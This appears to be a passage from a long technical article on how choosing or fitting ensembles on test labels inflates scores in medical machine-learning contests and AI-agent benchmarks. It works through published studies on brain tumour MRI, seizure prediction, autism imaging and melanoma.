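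Nested cross-validation has limits for contest teams. It estimates the performance of a selection procedure rather than of any one finished model, because each round may choose different settings. It also requires a procedure that a computer can repeat. A researcher who changes the method after seeing a disappointing outer score brings back the original problem of choosing by test score. Boulesteix and Strobl were reluctant to recommend nested cross-validation for choosing among whole classification methods, partly because of the computation it requires, and preferred a final test on untouched data whenever a study has about 150 patients or more.

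### Six models and 1,600 brain scans

Experiments on noise show that selection alone can produce a good score, but competition models contain real information. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, compared ways of fitting an ensemble on the real task of sorting MRI images into glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. The images came from a public Kaggle collection that merges three older datasets and is already divided into training and test folders. Asare trained six neural networks on 4,523 images from the training folder and kept the other 1,093 as a validation set. The test folder held 1,600 images, 400 per class.

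The main analysis used four ensembles of the six networks. The first two, a simple average and a majority vote, needed no fitting. The third was a weighted average, with non-negative weights that summed to one and were chosen to give the best probabilities on the validation set. The fourth was stacking, in which a logistic regression predicted the class from every network's probability for every class (24 inputs in all, on a logarithmic scale).

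As a separate check, Asare fitted the weighted average and the stacker by five-fold cross-fitting within the test set, so the prediction for each image came from a fit on the other four parts. Images known to come from the same patient stayed in the same part, as did near-identical images. The table shows the accuracy of each method. Its last column gives results on 1,675 images from a different collection, BDNeuro-MRI, for the methods Asare tested there.

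| Method | Labels used for fitting or choosing | Test set | BDNeuro-MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network on the test set | Test | 95.56% | 92.96% |
| Best single network on the validation set | Validation | 95.38% | 77.61% |
| Simple average | None | 95.44% | 94.99% |
| Majority vote | None | 95.44% | 94.99% |
| Weighted average | Validation | 95.50% | 78.33% |
| Stacking | Validation | 95.75% | 92.54% |
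| Weighted average | Test, cross-fitted | 95.25% | – |
| Stacking | Test, cross-fitted | 97.50% | – |

Stacking, with weights fitted on the validation set, got three more of the 1,600 images right than the best single network did. Asare compared the two with McNemar's test, which considers only the images that exactly one method gets right. There were 15 such images, of which stacking got nine right and the single network six. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 61% of the time (p = 0.61).

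The single network in this comparison had an advantage, because Asare picked it for having the best test score of the six. The advantage was small, because two networks differed in whether they were right on an average of only 1.8% of images, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8 between their mistakes. If all six were equally good, the best-of-K formula implies that the winner's test score would exceed its true performance by about 0.3 percentage points on average. That is more than the 0.19-point gap between stacking and the winner, so stacking could have had a small real benefit that the test didn't show.

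Cross-fitting on the test set changed the result, raising stacking's score to 97.50%. Stacking was right on 42 images that the best single network got wrong, and wrong on 11 that the network got right, a difference too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.0001).

### How cross-fitted stacking gained two points

The gain cannot come from memorising the answers to individual images, because the stacker never predicted an image that had been used to fit it. Asare attributes the gain to the stacker learning how the test folder differs from the training folder. A hospital using the model on its own scans would not have this information about the test collection, and Asare calls the stacker's score optimistically biased.

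The networks' shared errors support this reading. All six networks were wrong on 52 of the test images, so a method that always adopts one of their answers can reach an accuracy of at most 96.75%. The cross-fitted stacker made only 40 errors, so it must have got at least 12 of those 52 images right by giving an answer that no network had ranked first. It had learned to correct some of the mistakes that all six networks made, not just to choose among their answers.

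Such corrections could plausibly involve gliomas. Each network made between 71 and 88 errors on the test set, and between 63 and 71 of these were missed gliomas, which the networks mostly labelled as meningiomas. Images matched to two of the older datasets, SARTAJ and Br35H, made up about a quarter of the gliomas in the test folder but only 4% of those in the validation set. All six networks did worst on SARTAJ images, with accuracies of 80% to 85%, against 98% or more on images from the third source, Figshare. A stacker fitted on test labels could learn that a certain pattern of low-confidence "meningioma" predictions usually means glioma in the test folder. The collection's curator has raised concerns about label quality in SARTAJ, so some of those labels may be wrong, in which case part of the gain would come from reproducing labelling errors.

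A larger fitting set is not a convincing alternative explanation, because each cross-fitted stacker used about 1,280 images, not many more than the 1,093 in the validation set. The validation images were much less informative about errors, because the networks were 98% to 99% accurate on them and each had made only 7 to 18 mistakes from which a stacker could learn.

The weighted average gained nothing from the test labels. Its cross-fitted accuracy was 95.25%, four fewer images correct than with validation-fitted weights, a difference well within chance. Its six weights can only shift influence from one network to another, so when all six networks classify a glioma as a meningioma with high confidence, no set of weights can correct the error. The stacker has about 100 coefficients and can change the final answer it gives when the networks predict meningioma. Fitting to the same test labels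 can therefore inflate the accuracy of one type of ensemble by 2 points and that of another not at all.

Fitting and scoring a stacker on the same images would add bias from the fitted weights, a bias that cross-fitting removes. Asare did not run a version without cross-fitting, so the study doesn't show how much higher the score would have been.

The score after cross-fitting is a reasonable estimate of how accurate a stacker would be on this test folder after being fitted to about 1,280 labelled images from the same folder. This would be useful to a hospital that plans to label that many of its own scans and refit the ensemble. It is not comparable with the 95.56% of a network that never had such labels, and a contest organiser who ranked the two together would be rewarding access to the test labels.

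The protection against memorising is incomplete because patient identities were available only for the 305 of 1,600 images that were matched to Figshare. For the rest, Asare could keep near-identical images together but not different slices of the same patient's scan, so some patients may appear in both the fitting images and the scored images. A logistic regression with 24 inputs has little capacity to memorise individual patients, so any such overlap probably explains only a small part of the gain.

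### The same ensembles on a different collection

The BDNeuro-MRI results separate this kind of selection from distribution shift. Asare first had to remove 72% of the new collection because those images were near-duplicates of images in the Kaggle collection. Asare then used all the networks and weights from the first analysis unchanged, so none of the scores in the last column benefited from selection on the new images.

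The validation-fitted weighted average fell from 95.50% on the internal test set to 78.33% on the new images, while the simple average lost less than half a point. The weighted average gave 71% of the total weight to one network, MedSigLIP-448, which had the best validation accuracy but happened to perform badly on the new images. The drop was therefore due to distribution shift and the choice of weights, and the internal test results gave no sign of this weakness. Selection had not inflated the internal test score, since the weights were fitted on other images and the simple average had scored almost the same.

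Asare didn't report how the cross-fitted stacker performed on these images. That result would have tested the explanation most directly, because corrections specific to the Kaggle test folder shouldn't help on a different collection. The validation-fitted stacker fell to 92.54%, but it had never learned those corrections.

Near-duplicate images also inflate the study's scores, even when no ensemble is chosen. Of the 1,600 test images, 36% had a near-duplicate in the training folder. On the 773 images with no duplicate and no patient known to appear in that folder, the six networks' accuracy was 90.3% to 91.7%, about 4 points lower. Duplicates may not explain the whole drop, because the filter also removed nearly all the Figshare images, on which the networks did very well. The problem affects all six networks similarly and provides little evidence of whether an ensemble was chosen fairly.

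### AI agents that choose their own final entry

AI agents can now do much of a contest team's work, and they leave a record of every solution they tried, so researchers can choose the final submission again using different information. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues did this in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025) with 22 past contests from *MLE-bench*, OpenAI's benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions. An agent had 24 hours to write, run and improve programs for a contest. It scored each solution by five-fold cross-validation and submitted the best one. The benchmark then scored the submission on separate test data and awarded a medal if it would have placed high enough among the human entrants.

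The best agent won medals in 47.7% of attempts. If the agents had submitted the solution with the best test score instead of the best validation score, the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search method. These results are not specific to medicine, because the medal rate pools 22 tasks that include text, audio and tabular data as well as images (*Evolutionary Ensemble Search*, 2026).

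It is tempting to read the 9 to 13 points as the selection optimism of a team that peeks at the test set, but they mix two things. Let A be the solution chosen by test score and B the one chosen by validation score. B's test score played no part in its selection, so on average it equals B's true performance. The expected gap is therefore

A's test score − B's test score = (A's test score − A's true performance) + (A's true performance − B's true performance).

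The first bracket is selection optimism, and the second is the real benefit, if any, of choosing with test labels instead of validation labels. Separating them would require scoring A again on a third dataset. The experiment directly measures the advantage a cheating entrant would have over an honest one in the published ranking.

Toledo and colleagues described the gap as systematic overfitting. In *AIRA2*, a follow-up with many of the same authors, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected instead that the agents' validation scores were unreliable. The agents had split the data themselves and reported their own results, so a solution could win through a lucky split. In some runs, a bug in the scoring code gave a solution a perfect score, and no correctly scored solution could then replace it.

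The new system fixed the data split in advance. Agents could train on 80% of the labelled data. A hidden 10% supplied the scores that guided the search, and another hidden 10% was used only to choose the final solution. On 30 MLE-bench contests, agents using this split reached an average percentile rank of 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours, where 100 means first place among the human entrants. Without it, they reached 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. Choosing the final solution by test score instead would have raised the system's average by about 4 percentile-rank points. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 9 to 13 points, which counted medals on a different set of tasks.

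Hambardzumyan and colleagues then tried choosing the final solution with the same 10% of the data that had guided the whole search. The result was only marginally worse than with the untouched 10%. They conclude that noise, not memorisation of the data, caused the earlier decline. But keeping a solution because of a lucky split is still choosing the highest of several noisy scores, so the finding doesn't rule out selection optimism. It suggests that many rounds of feedback from one fixed dataset caused little of the extra harm that adaptive selection can cause in theory. The researchers add that this may change as agents get more computing power.

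*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only the amount of noise in the validation scores. The system under test repeatedly revised an AI agent and kept a revision if it scored higher on validation tasks. With one validation run per candidate, an ordinary revision would occasionally score about 80% by luck. Later revisions could not beat that score, and progress stopped within four rounds. Averaging 16 runs per candidate raised the mean final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%, but required 16 times as much validation. The tasks were not medical, but the same thing can happen to a team building an ensemble step by step on a small validation set. An early combination that scores well by luck can inflate the team's reported result and prevent it from accepting better combinations later.

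Repeating a result helps show whether it was luck only if the repeat involves new randomness. In *Evolutionary Ensemble Search*, the developers could see the test grades while they worked on the system, and the headline figure counts the best medal recorded for each task. The paper warns that this figure does not estimate how a finished, unchanged agent would perform. It lists three confirmations per task. Some are newly trained models, but others resubmit the same file of predictions, which gets the same score on the same test set, including any part due to luck.

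## Contest ensembles chosen on the data that scored them

After a contest, researchers who have the entries and the test labels can combine the best entries and check whether the combination beats the winner. Reuben, Karoly and colleagues did this with eight algorithms for predicting epileptic seizures in *Ensembling crowdsourced seizure prediction algorithms using long-term human intracranial EEG* (2020). Traut, Heuer and colleagues did it with ten algorithms for diagnosing autism from brain scans in *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (2022). Both studies made a choice using the labels that also produced their headline score, but at a different step in each.

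| | Seizure prediction | Autism diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Data for choosing the entries | Private test set | Private test set |
| Data for fitting the weights | Private test set | Not stated in the main article |
| Data for choosing which ensemble to report | Larger held-out set | No such choice described |
| Data behind the headline AUC | Larger held-out set | Private test set |
| Headline AUC | 0.785 | 0.80 |
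| AUC on data that played no part in any choice | None reported | 0.72 |

If an ensemble's weights are fitted on one dataset and the ensemble is scored on another, even severe overfitting of the weights can't inflate that score, but choosing the ensemble because it scored highest on the second dataset can.

### Eight algorithms for predicting seizures

The seizure contest ran on Kaggle and used recordings from an earlier trial of an implanted device that warned people with epilepsy of coming seizures. The organisers used recordings from the three patients whose seizures had been hardest to predict in that trial. According to *Prediction of Seizure Recurrence. A Note of Caution*, 478 teams submitted more than 10,000 algorithms, and the recordings came from 16 electrodes over an average of 442 days. Teams received ten-minute clips and had to estimate the probability that each one was preictal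 (from the run-up to a seizure) rather than interictal (from between seizures).

Afterwards, eight of the top teams had their algorithms tested on many more clips from the same three patients. This held-out set had 59,712 clips, against 1,888 in the contest's whole test set. Reuben and colleagues then built ensembles from the eight algorithms as follows:

1. They took every combination of two or more teams. Eight teams form 256 subsets, and leaving out the empty one and the eight single teams gives 247.
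2. For each patient separately, they trained a small neural network to turn the chosen teams' probabilities for a clip into one probability. The training clips came from the contest's private test set.
3. They repeated this at six strengths of regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights, which made 1,482 ensembles. They trained each one three times.
4. They scored all of them on the held-out set and reported the ones with the highest AUC.

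The bias comes entirely from the fourth step, because the first three did not use the held-out labels. If Reuben and colleagues had chosen one of the 1,482 ensembles in advance, its held-out AUC would have been a fair estimate of its performance on these patients.

Another weakness of the fitting was the shortage of data. The contest's test set had only about 53 preictal clips from patient 1 and 60 from each of the others, and the private test set was only part of it. The paper used networks with 12 hidden units. Assuming the usual constant terms, such a network has 74 adjustable numbers when it combines three teams and 134 when it combines all eight. Overfitting to so few examples may be one reason so few ensembles beat the best single team. The paper describes only ensembles with fitted weights, so it doesn't compare them with a simple average, which would have avoided the problem.

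### What the search found

With the three patients pooled, only 5% of the ensembles had a higher AUC than the best single team, and the best ensemble reached 0.785. Reuben and colleagues also repeated the analysis after multiplying each prediction by the probability of a seizure at that time of day.

| Held-out data | Best single team | Best ensemble | Gain | Ensembles above best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
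| All patients | H, 0.766 | A, F, H: 0.785 | 0.019 | 5% |
| Patient 1 | F, 0.779 | D, F, H: 0.791 | 0.012 | 3% |
| Patient 2 | A, 0.826 | A, F, G, H: 0.831 | 0.004 | 1% |
| Patient 3 | H, 0.726 | A, B, C, E, H: 0.735 | 0.009 | 25% |
| **With time of day** | | | | |
| All patients | H, 0.802 | A, F, G, H: 0.815 | 0.013 | 5% |
| Patient 1 | F, 0.740 | A, D, F, G, H: 0.758 | 0.018 | 0.07% |
| Patient 2 | A, 0.875 | A, G: 0.879 | 0.005 | 1% |
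| Patient 3 | H, 0.760 | A, F, H: 0.764 | 0.004 | 9% |

Without the time of day, the pooled gain is larger than the gain in any one patient. A plausible reason, other than luck, is that the ensemble could rely on a different team for each patient, which no single team's algorithm could do. Each patient had a separately trained network, and the best pooled ensemble combines teams A, F and H, which were the best for patients 2, 1 and 3 respectively.

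The results for patient 1 look more like luck. The three best ensembles all used the strongest regularization, but once the time of day was factored in, the three best used no regularization. The new weighting may have changed which setting works best, but such a swing would also be likely if small chance differences decided the top places.

The 0.07% for patient 1 is also odd. It equals one ensemble in 1,482, but Reuben and colleagues list three that beat team F. Three in 4,446 is also 0.07%, so the percentages probably count each ensemble's three training runs separately. If so, each listed ensemble beat team F in only one of its three runs, and the search selected lucky training runs as well as good combinations.

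For patient 3, a quarter of the ensembles beat the best team, H. This may not be stronger evidence than a single high score, because the ensembles share members and were scored on the same clips. If team H scored a little low on those clips by chance, hundreds of similar ensembles could beat it at once.

### Two different baselines

The paper's table and text use different teams' scores as the score to beat. The table gives 0.766 as the best original AUC, which is team H's score (0.76632), while the significance tests in the text use 0.762, which is team A's (0.76151). With the time of day included, the scores are 0.80208 for H and 0.79684 for A.

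Reuben and colleagues don't explain why they tested against team A when team H did better on the held-out data. Team A may have ranked higher in the contest itself, which would make it the natural choice before the held-out scores were known. But the best of the 1,482 ensembles was chosen by its held-out score and team A wasn't, so comparing the two exaggerates the benefit of ensembling. Team H is a fairer comparison because its held-out score is also the highest of a group, though a group of only eight.

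The choice of baseline affects the significance results. Without correction for multiple comparisons, 58 ensembles were significantly better than team A. The lowest of them had an AUC of 0.775, which was 0.013 above A. The same margin over team H would require an AUC of about 0.780, which at least the top three ensembles reached. With the time of day included, 15 ensembles were significantly better than A, and the smallest margin was 0.016. The same margin over H would require 0.818, but the best ensemble reached 0.815, so probably none of the 15 would have been significantly better than H.

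No gain was significant after the correction, whichever team was the baseline. Reuben and colleagues used the Bonferroni method, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 1,482 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.00003. That is too strict for ensembles as similar as these, so a real gain could have failed the test. But the test they cite for comparing AUCs treats every clip as independent. Up to six ten-minute clips can come from the 65 minutes before one seizure, and an algorithm that misses one of them will often miss the others. Treating them as independent makes the uncorrected results look more certain than they are.

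### How much of the gain came from the search

The best-of-K formula gives a rough answer. It needs the standard error of an AUC, and when interictal clips greatly outnumber preictal ones, the number of preictal clips m largely determines it:

SE ≈ √((2A²/(1 + A) − A²)/m),

where A is the AUC. The held-out set had about 2,900 preictal clips, so an AUC of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.005. If the six clips before a seizure carry only as much information as one, m falls to about 480 and the standard error rises to 0.0125.

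If all the candidates were equally good and their scores correlated at 0.9, the best of the 1,482 scores would be too high by 3.4 × √0.1 standard errors, or between 0.005 and 0.013. The gain over team H would be less inflated, because H's own score was also inflated by being the best of eight, for which c(K) is 1.4. Subtracting 1.4 from 3.4 leaves 2.0 × √0.1 standard errors, or between 0.003 and 0.008.

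The observed pooled gain was 0.019, so on these assumptions the search explains less than half of it. The rest could be chance or a real advantage, such as relying on different teams for different patients. For single patients, the same calculation gives an inflation of 0.005 to 0.014, because each patient supplied fewer preictal clips. The observed gains were 0.012, 0.004 and 0.009, so selection alone could explain all of them.

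These figures are only a guide. The correlation of 0.9 is a guess, and the candidates were clearly not equally good, since most ensembles did worse than the best team.

### The search for an upper bound

Reuben and colleagues justify the search as a way to find out whether the contest had already reached the limit of what is possible for these patients. They tried every combination "to search for an upper bound on performance", and concluded that the winning algorithms had probably reached that limit for black-box machine learning.

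The selection bias is mostly harmless for this purpose. The search tends to overstate the gain and still found only 0.019, so combining these eight algorithms in this way probably can't yield a much larger gain. But it would be a mistake to quote 0.785 as the AUC to expect from the chosen ensemble on new patients.

The bound, however, applies only to one kind of network trained on a small number of clips, and a combiner with more training data might do better. Several entries were also ensembles already, including team A's, which combined 11 algorithms from four people, so the baseline probably already included much of the benefit of ensembling. Including the time of day raised team H's pooled AUC by 0.036, almost twice the gain from the whole search, although it made predictions worse for patient 1. Reuben and colleagues expect further progress from sleep-wake rhythms, longer cycles in seizure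 risk and separate algorithms for different types of seizure.

### How to measure the bias in the seizure study

The held-out set was large enough to measure directly how much choosing the best ensemble inflated its score. Reuben and colleagues could have divided the set in two, keeping all clips from one seizure together, then chosen the best ensemble on one half and scored it on the other. Swapping the halves and averaging the two scores would give a fair score for the whole selection procedure. The average drop in the winner's score between the half used to choose it and the other half would estimate the inflation. That estimate would be somewhat too high for the full set, because scores on half the data are noisier by a factor of about 1.4.

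An easier option would have been to make every choice, including the teams and the regularization, by cross-validation within the private test set, leaving the held-out data for a single final test. The final score would have been fair, even though the choices would have been poor with so few preictal clips.

If the halves came from different periods, a fixed ensemble, such as all eight teams at one regularization setting, would be a useful control, because recordings from inside the brain can change over months. An earlier seizure contest, with data from both dogs and people, shows why a control is needed. *Crowdsourcing reproducible seizure forecasting in human and canine epilepsy* (Brinkmann, Wagenaar and colleagues, 2016) reports that the winner scored an AUC of 0.84. When the top ten participants classified new clips after the contest, their performance fell by 6.5% on average, with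 individual falls from 0.3% to 20.2%. Some of this fall must have occurred because the top ten were selected on scores that were partly luck, but without an entry that nobody had chosen by score, we can't separate that effect from any difference between the old clips and the new ones.

### Ten algorithms for diagnosing autism

In the 2018 autism contest, participants used MRI data to tell people with autism from controls. The data described the brain's anatomy and how activity in different regions rose and fell together while the person rested. The public dataset had 1,150 people, 549 of them with autism, from ABIDE, a collection of scans from 24 centres. The private test set had 967 people, 398 with autism. Most were also from ABIDE, but about 200 came from the Robert Debré hospital in Paris, which was meant to be absent from the public data.

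Participants submitted code and never received the private data. During the contest they saw only a cross-validated score on the public dataset. At the end, each team chose one submission, which the organisers trained on the public data and scored on the private test set. Traut and colleagues count 589 submissions from 61 teams in their results, though they describe the contest as having 146 participants and about 720 submissions. The ten teams with the best private scores won prizes. The contest page of Paris-Saclay CDS, the data-science centre that ran the platform, lists €3,000 for first place, €2,000 for second, €1,000 for third and €500 for each of the other seven.

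### High public scores that did not last

Selection had inflated the contest's public scores even before any entries were blended. Traut and colleagues plotted every final submission's public score against its private one. Entries with a public AUC between 0.6 and 0.8 did about equally well on the private test set, but those above 0.8 did not keep their advantage. Between May and July, public scores also rose without a comparable rise in private ones. Deep-learning entries overfitted most, while simpler methods such as logistic regression overfitted less.

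Traut and colleagues think the likely cause is that participants based their choices on the public cross-validation score. The entries with moderate scores act as a rough control, because their scores should also have fallen if the patients in the private set had been harder to classify.

The participants had no reason to overfit, because only the private score counted for prizes. They did so anyway, but this did not make the private scores unfair.

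### Fifty-six people in both datasets

After awarding the prizes, the organisers discovered a separate flaw in the private test set. It included 56 people from the Robert Debré hospital who were also in the public ABIDE dataset. An algorithm trained on these people's public scans could recognise the individuals in the private test set instead of signs of autism.

Traut and colleagues removed the 56 people from all later analyses and compared the order of the ten winners before and after. They call the ranking relatively stable, based on a Spearman correlation of 0.77, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. For ten entries, a correlation of 0.77 means the squared changes in rank add up to 38, so a typical entry moved by about two places. A shift of that size could easily decide who gets €3,000 and who gets €500. The comparison also covers only the ten winners,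 so it doesn't show whether an eleventh team should have been among them.

The organisers had already picked the ten entries using scores that included the duplicated people, so removing the duplicates corrects only the later scores. Any entry that was picked because it recognised those people would score lower after their removal, so the flawed selection makes the blend a little worse but does not inflate its reported AUC.

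### The blend of the ten winners

Traut and colleagues combined the ten winners using what they call a blending approach, citing Caruana and colleagues' paper on greedy ensemble selection. On the private test set, the best single entry had an AUC of 0.799 and the blend had an AUC of 0.80. The blend's score is rounded to two decimals and could be anything from 0.795 to 0.805, so it's unclear from the published scores whether blending helped. Seven of the ten winners already combined several predictions of their own, so averaging them again had less to add.

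The private labels influenced which ten entries went into the blend. They may also have influenced the weights, but the main article doesn't state which data the blend was fitted on. According to Paris-Saclay CDS's *RAMP execution*, the platform's standard procedure scores each submission on validation folds as well as on a separate test set, so Traut and colleagues could have fitted the weights on predictions for the public data. It should be possible to check whether they did, because they have published their analysis scripts, as their *autism challenge* code page explains.

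The answer probably makes little difference. With ten free weights and 967 people, the formula for fitted weights gives a gap in squared error of only 2% of the noise variance, and the effect on AUC is probably small too.

Choosing the ten entries could have mattered slightly more. With 398 people with autism and 569 controls, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.015. If all 61 entries were equally good and their scores correlated at 0.9, the highest score would be about 0.011 too high, and the ten highest would be about 0.007 too high on average. At a correlation of 0.6, the figures would be 0.022 and 0.014. The real bias should be smaller because the entries were far from equally good.

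A bias of 0.01 would not change the conclusion that the scans contain information about autism, but it matters for judging what the contest achieved. The organisers gave all entrants a basic starting program. When they changed one setting, replacing a map of 39 brain regions with one of 249, the program's private AUC rose from 0.716 to 0.790. The best entry beat that by only 0.009, which is no more than the bias expected from picking the best of 61 similar entries.

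### The fall to 0.72 on EU-AIMS

After the contest, Traut and colleagues tested the blend on 628 people from EU-AIMS, a European study of autism. The AUC was 0.721, almost 0.08 lower than on the private test set. The organisers had made no choices based on scores from these people, so the lower AUC is a fair estimate of how well the blend works on them.

Selection explains only a small part of the fall, between 0.007 and 0.014 on the assumptions above. Chance is also unlikely to explain the rest, because the difference between two AUCs from samples of these sizes has a standard error of about 0.025, and the fall is three times that. The models also kept roughly the same order on EU-AIMS as on the private test set. If the winners had been mainly lucky, their order should have changed a lot. A distribution shift that makes everyone harder to classify would lower all the scores but leave the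 order much the same.

Traut and colleagues suggest IQ as the reason, and say that this is speculation. It was the most pronounced difference they saw between the samples:

| | Public dataset | Private test set | EU-AIMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IQ, controls | 112.9 | 112.4 | 103.6 |
| Mean IQ, autism | 105.9 | 104.6 | 98.6 |
| Male, controls | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Male, autism | 86% | 88% | 73% |

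Both groups in EU-AIMS had lower average IQs than in the contest, and the gap between the groups was 5 points instead of 7 or 8. If the algorithms had partly learned to detect brain features that go with IQ, both differences could have lowered their performance. The paper includes no test of this, such as scoring the blend only on EU-AIMS participants whose IQs match the contest's.

The sex ratios are another possible explanation. A rule that predicts autism for every male and no female would have an AUC of 0.60 on the private test set but only 0.54 on EU-AIMS. Traut and colleagues found that giving the algorithms age and sex in addition to the scans raised the AUC only from 0.79 to 0.80, so direct use of sex can't explain much. But brain size and other measurements differ between the sexes, so an algorithm could get some of the same information from the scans alone. That would have helped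 it more in the contest than on EU-AIMS.

Scores don't always fall at a new hospital. On the people from Robert Debré who were not in ABIDE, the median AUC was 0.809, compared with 0.768 on the rest, even though that hospital used a weaker scanner than all the others. With only about 200 people, the difference could be chance. Still, an organiser who had used only that hospital as the external check would have concluded that the algorithms worked equally well elsewhere.

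The paper's abstract gives both 0.80 and 0.72, but Université Paris-Saclay's *Understanding the heterogeneity of autism forms*, an article for the public, reports only the higher figure, though it adds that the results are not good enough for clinical use. At one threshold, the blend detected 88% of people with autism but flagged half of the controls. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 3% of controls but detected only 25% of people with autism. These rates come from the private test set, so the blend would probably do worse on people like those in EU-AIMS.

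Two further analyses would separate the causes of the fall without new scans. To measure selection, the organisers could split the private test set at random, choose the ten best entries and fit the blend on one half, then score the blend on both halves. The average difference over many random splits would estimate the selection optimism, including any from fitting the weights. To measure the shift, they could take an algorithm that nobody had chosen by its private score and score it on both the private test set and EU-AIMS. The original starting program, with its 39-region map, would work because the organisers wrote it before the contest began. If its AUC also fell by about 0.07, the shift would explain nearly all of the blend's decline. If its AUC hardly fell, either selection inflated the blend's score more than the formula suggests, or the winning entries relied more than the starting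 program did on features specific to the contest's data.

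## Contest ensembles fitted on one set and scored on another

The seizure search picked its best ensemble by the same scores it reported. The organisers of three other contests fitted their ensembles' weights on one group of cases and scored the ensembles on another. The tasks were recognising melanoma, finding breast cancer on mammograms, and predicting who would test positive for COVID-19 or be hospitalised with it.

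| Step | Melanoma | Breast cancer | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the entries | 900 contest images | Washington training set and outside data | Patients tested March–July 2020 |
| Choosing the members | None (all 25 teams), or 279 test images | Washington evaluation set | Patients tested July 2020–January 2021 |
| Fitting the weights | The same 279 test images | Washington training and leaderboard sets | Patients tested July 2020–January 2021 |
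| Reported score | The other 100 test images | Washington evaluation set and Karolinska Institute | Patients tested January–March 2021 |

In the breast cancer contest, the organisers used the Washington evaluation set both to choose the ensemble's members and to score the ensemble, so only the Karolinska score is not affected by that selection.

### Five ways to combine 25 melanoma algorithms

In 2016 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) held a contest on telling melanomas from moles and other benign spots. Twenty-five teams trained on 900 images and scored each of 379 test images for how likely it was to show melanoma. Marchetti, Codella and colleagues (2018), in *Results of the 2016 International Skin Imaging Collaboration International Symposium*, combined the 25 teams' outputs in five ways and compared the results with eight dermatologists' judgments of 100 of the test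 images.

Two of the methods need no labels: a simple average of the 25 scores, and an average of the teams' yes-or-no votes at a cut-off of 0.5. The other three learn from labelled cases:

- *Greedy fusion* ranks the teams by average precision, which measures how many of the images an algorithm flags are really melanomas, averaged over different thresholds. It averages the top team's output with the second's, then adds the third's and so on, and keeps the number of teams that scores best. Unlike Caruana's procedure, it can't skip a team or pick one twice.
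- A *linear support vector machine* (SVM) gives each team's output a weight and looks for the cut-off that best separates melanomas from benign spots.
- A *nonlinear SVM* can also bend this relationship, for example by ignoring a team's output until it is high.

The two SVMs and greedy fusion were trained on the 279 test images that the dermatologists did not see. The 100 scored images therefore did not affect the SVMs' weights or which 16 of the 25 teams greedy fusion kept.

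The table gives results on the 100 images. Specificity is the share of benign spots that a method correctly calls benign. The two specificity columns report it at the dermatologists' average sensitivity (the share of melanomas they caught), which was 82% when they classified a spot and 89% when they decided whether to take a biopsy.

| | AUC | Average precision | Specificity at 82% sensitivity | Specificity at 89% sensitivity |
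|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | 0.79 | 0.84 | 62% | 38% |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.86 | 78% | 66% |
| Vote | 0.86 | 0.86 | 82% | 60% |
| Greedy fusion | 0.86 | 0.87 | 76% | 64% |
| Linear SVM | 0.82 | 0.85 | 68% | 42% |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.82 | 0.86 | 68% | 34% |
| Dermatologists, average | – | – | 59% | 47% |

Learning from labels barely helped. Greedy fusion did about as well as the plain average, and both SVMs did worse on every measure except average precision, where the differences were tiny.

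A shortage of melanomas probably explains much of this. The test set had 75, of which 50 went to the dermatologists and 25 were left for fitting. The linear SVM therefore had 25 weights to fit from 25 melanomas, whereas the brain tumour stacker that gained two points from test labels had about 1,280 images in four balanced classes. Greedy fusion had to learn only the ranking of the teams and how many to keep.

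Melanomas made up 9% of the fitting images but 50% of the scored ones. Marchetti and colleagues also excluded from the 100 scored images any benign spots that no pathologist had examined, so the easiest benign cases probably stayed in the fitting set. The SVMs may have performed worse on the scored images because of these differences as well as overfitting.

### How firm the melanoma results are

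With 50 melanomas and 50 benign spots, an AUC of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.04. The difference between two methods is less uncertain because both were scored on the same images, but the SVMs' AUC being 0.04 lower still only suggests that they perform worse.

The gain over single algorithms is better supported, especially at 89% sensitivity. At 82% sensitivity, greedy fusion correctly classified seven more of the 50 benign spots than the contest winner (p = 0.13). At 89%, it correctly classified 13 more (p = 0.009). Both p-values are consistent with a test that assumes two separate groups of images. A paired test such as McNemar's could have given stronger evidence.

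Marchetti and colleagues chose greedy fusion as their main ensemble because it had the highest average precision on the 100 images, so this one choice used the scored data. The choice did little harm, because the margin was only 0.01 and the specificity they then compared with the dermatologists' was lower for greedy fusion than for the average or the vote.

A bigger problem is that the abstract compares an AUC of 0.86 for greedy fusion with one of 0.71 for the dermatologists. The dermatologists gave only yes-or-no answers, and the AUC of a single yes-or-no rule is the mean of its sensitivity and specificity. The same calculation for greedy fusion at 82% sensitivity gives 0.79, so the like-for-like gap is 0.08 instead of 0.15.

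Splitting one test collection can show that the weights didn't simply memorise the answers to the scored images, but not how the ensemble would do elsewhere, because both parts share the collection's peculiarities. The organisers had dropped 273 of 1,552 lesions, mainly for poor focus or framing, and the contest had no seborrheic keratoses, common benign growths that can look like melanoma. If some algorithms relied on the look of one clinic's photographs, they could have done so equally well in both parts. The published methods also describe a random split by lesion and don't mention keeping each patient's lesions together.

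### Choosing and weighting the mammography algorithms

The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, which ran in 2016 and 2017, had data from a second hospital system for testing. Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020) describe the contest in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*. Entrants had to predict whether a woman would be diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of her mammogram. The main data covered 85,580 women and came from Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health system. The organisers used 50% of these data for training, 20% for the leaderboard and 30% for the final evaluation.

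According to *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud*, 57 teams submitted 310 models. Each team could have at most nine submissions scored on the leaderboard. The final evaluation, which 31 teams reached, included 283 women with cancer. The organisers then invited the eight best teams to refine their algorithms and build an ensemble together.

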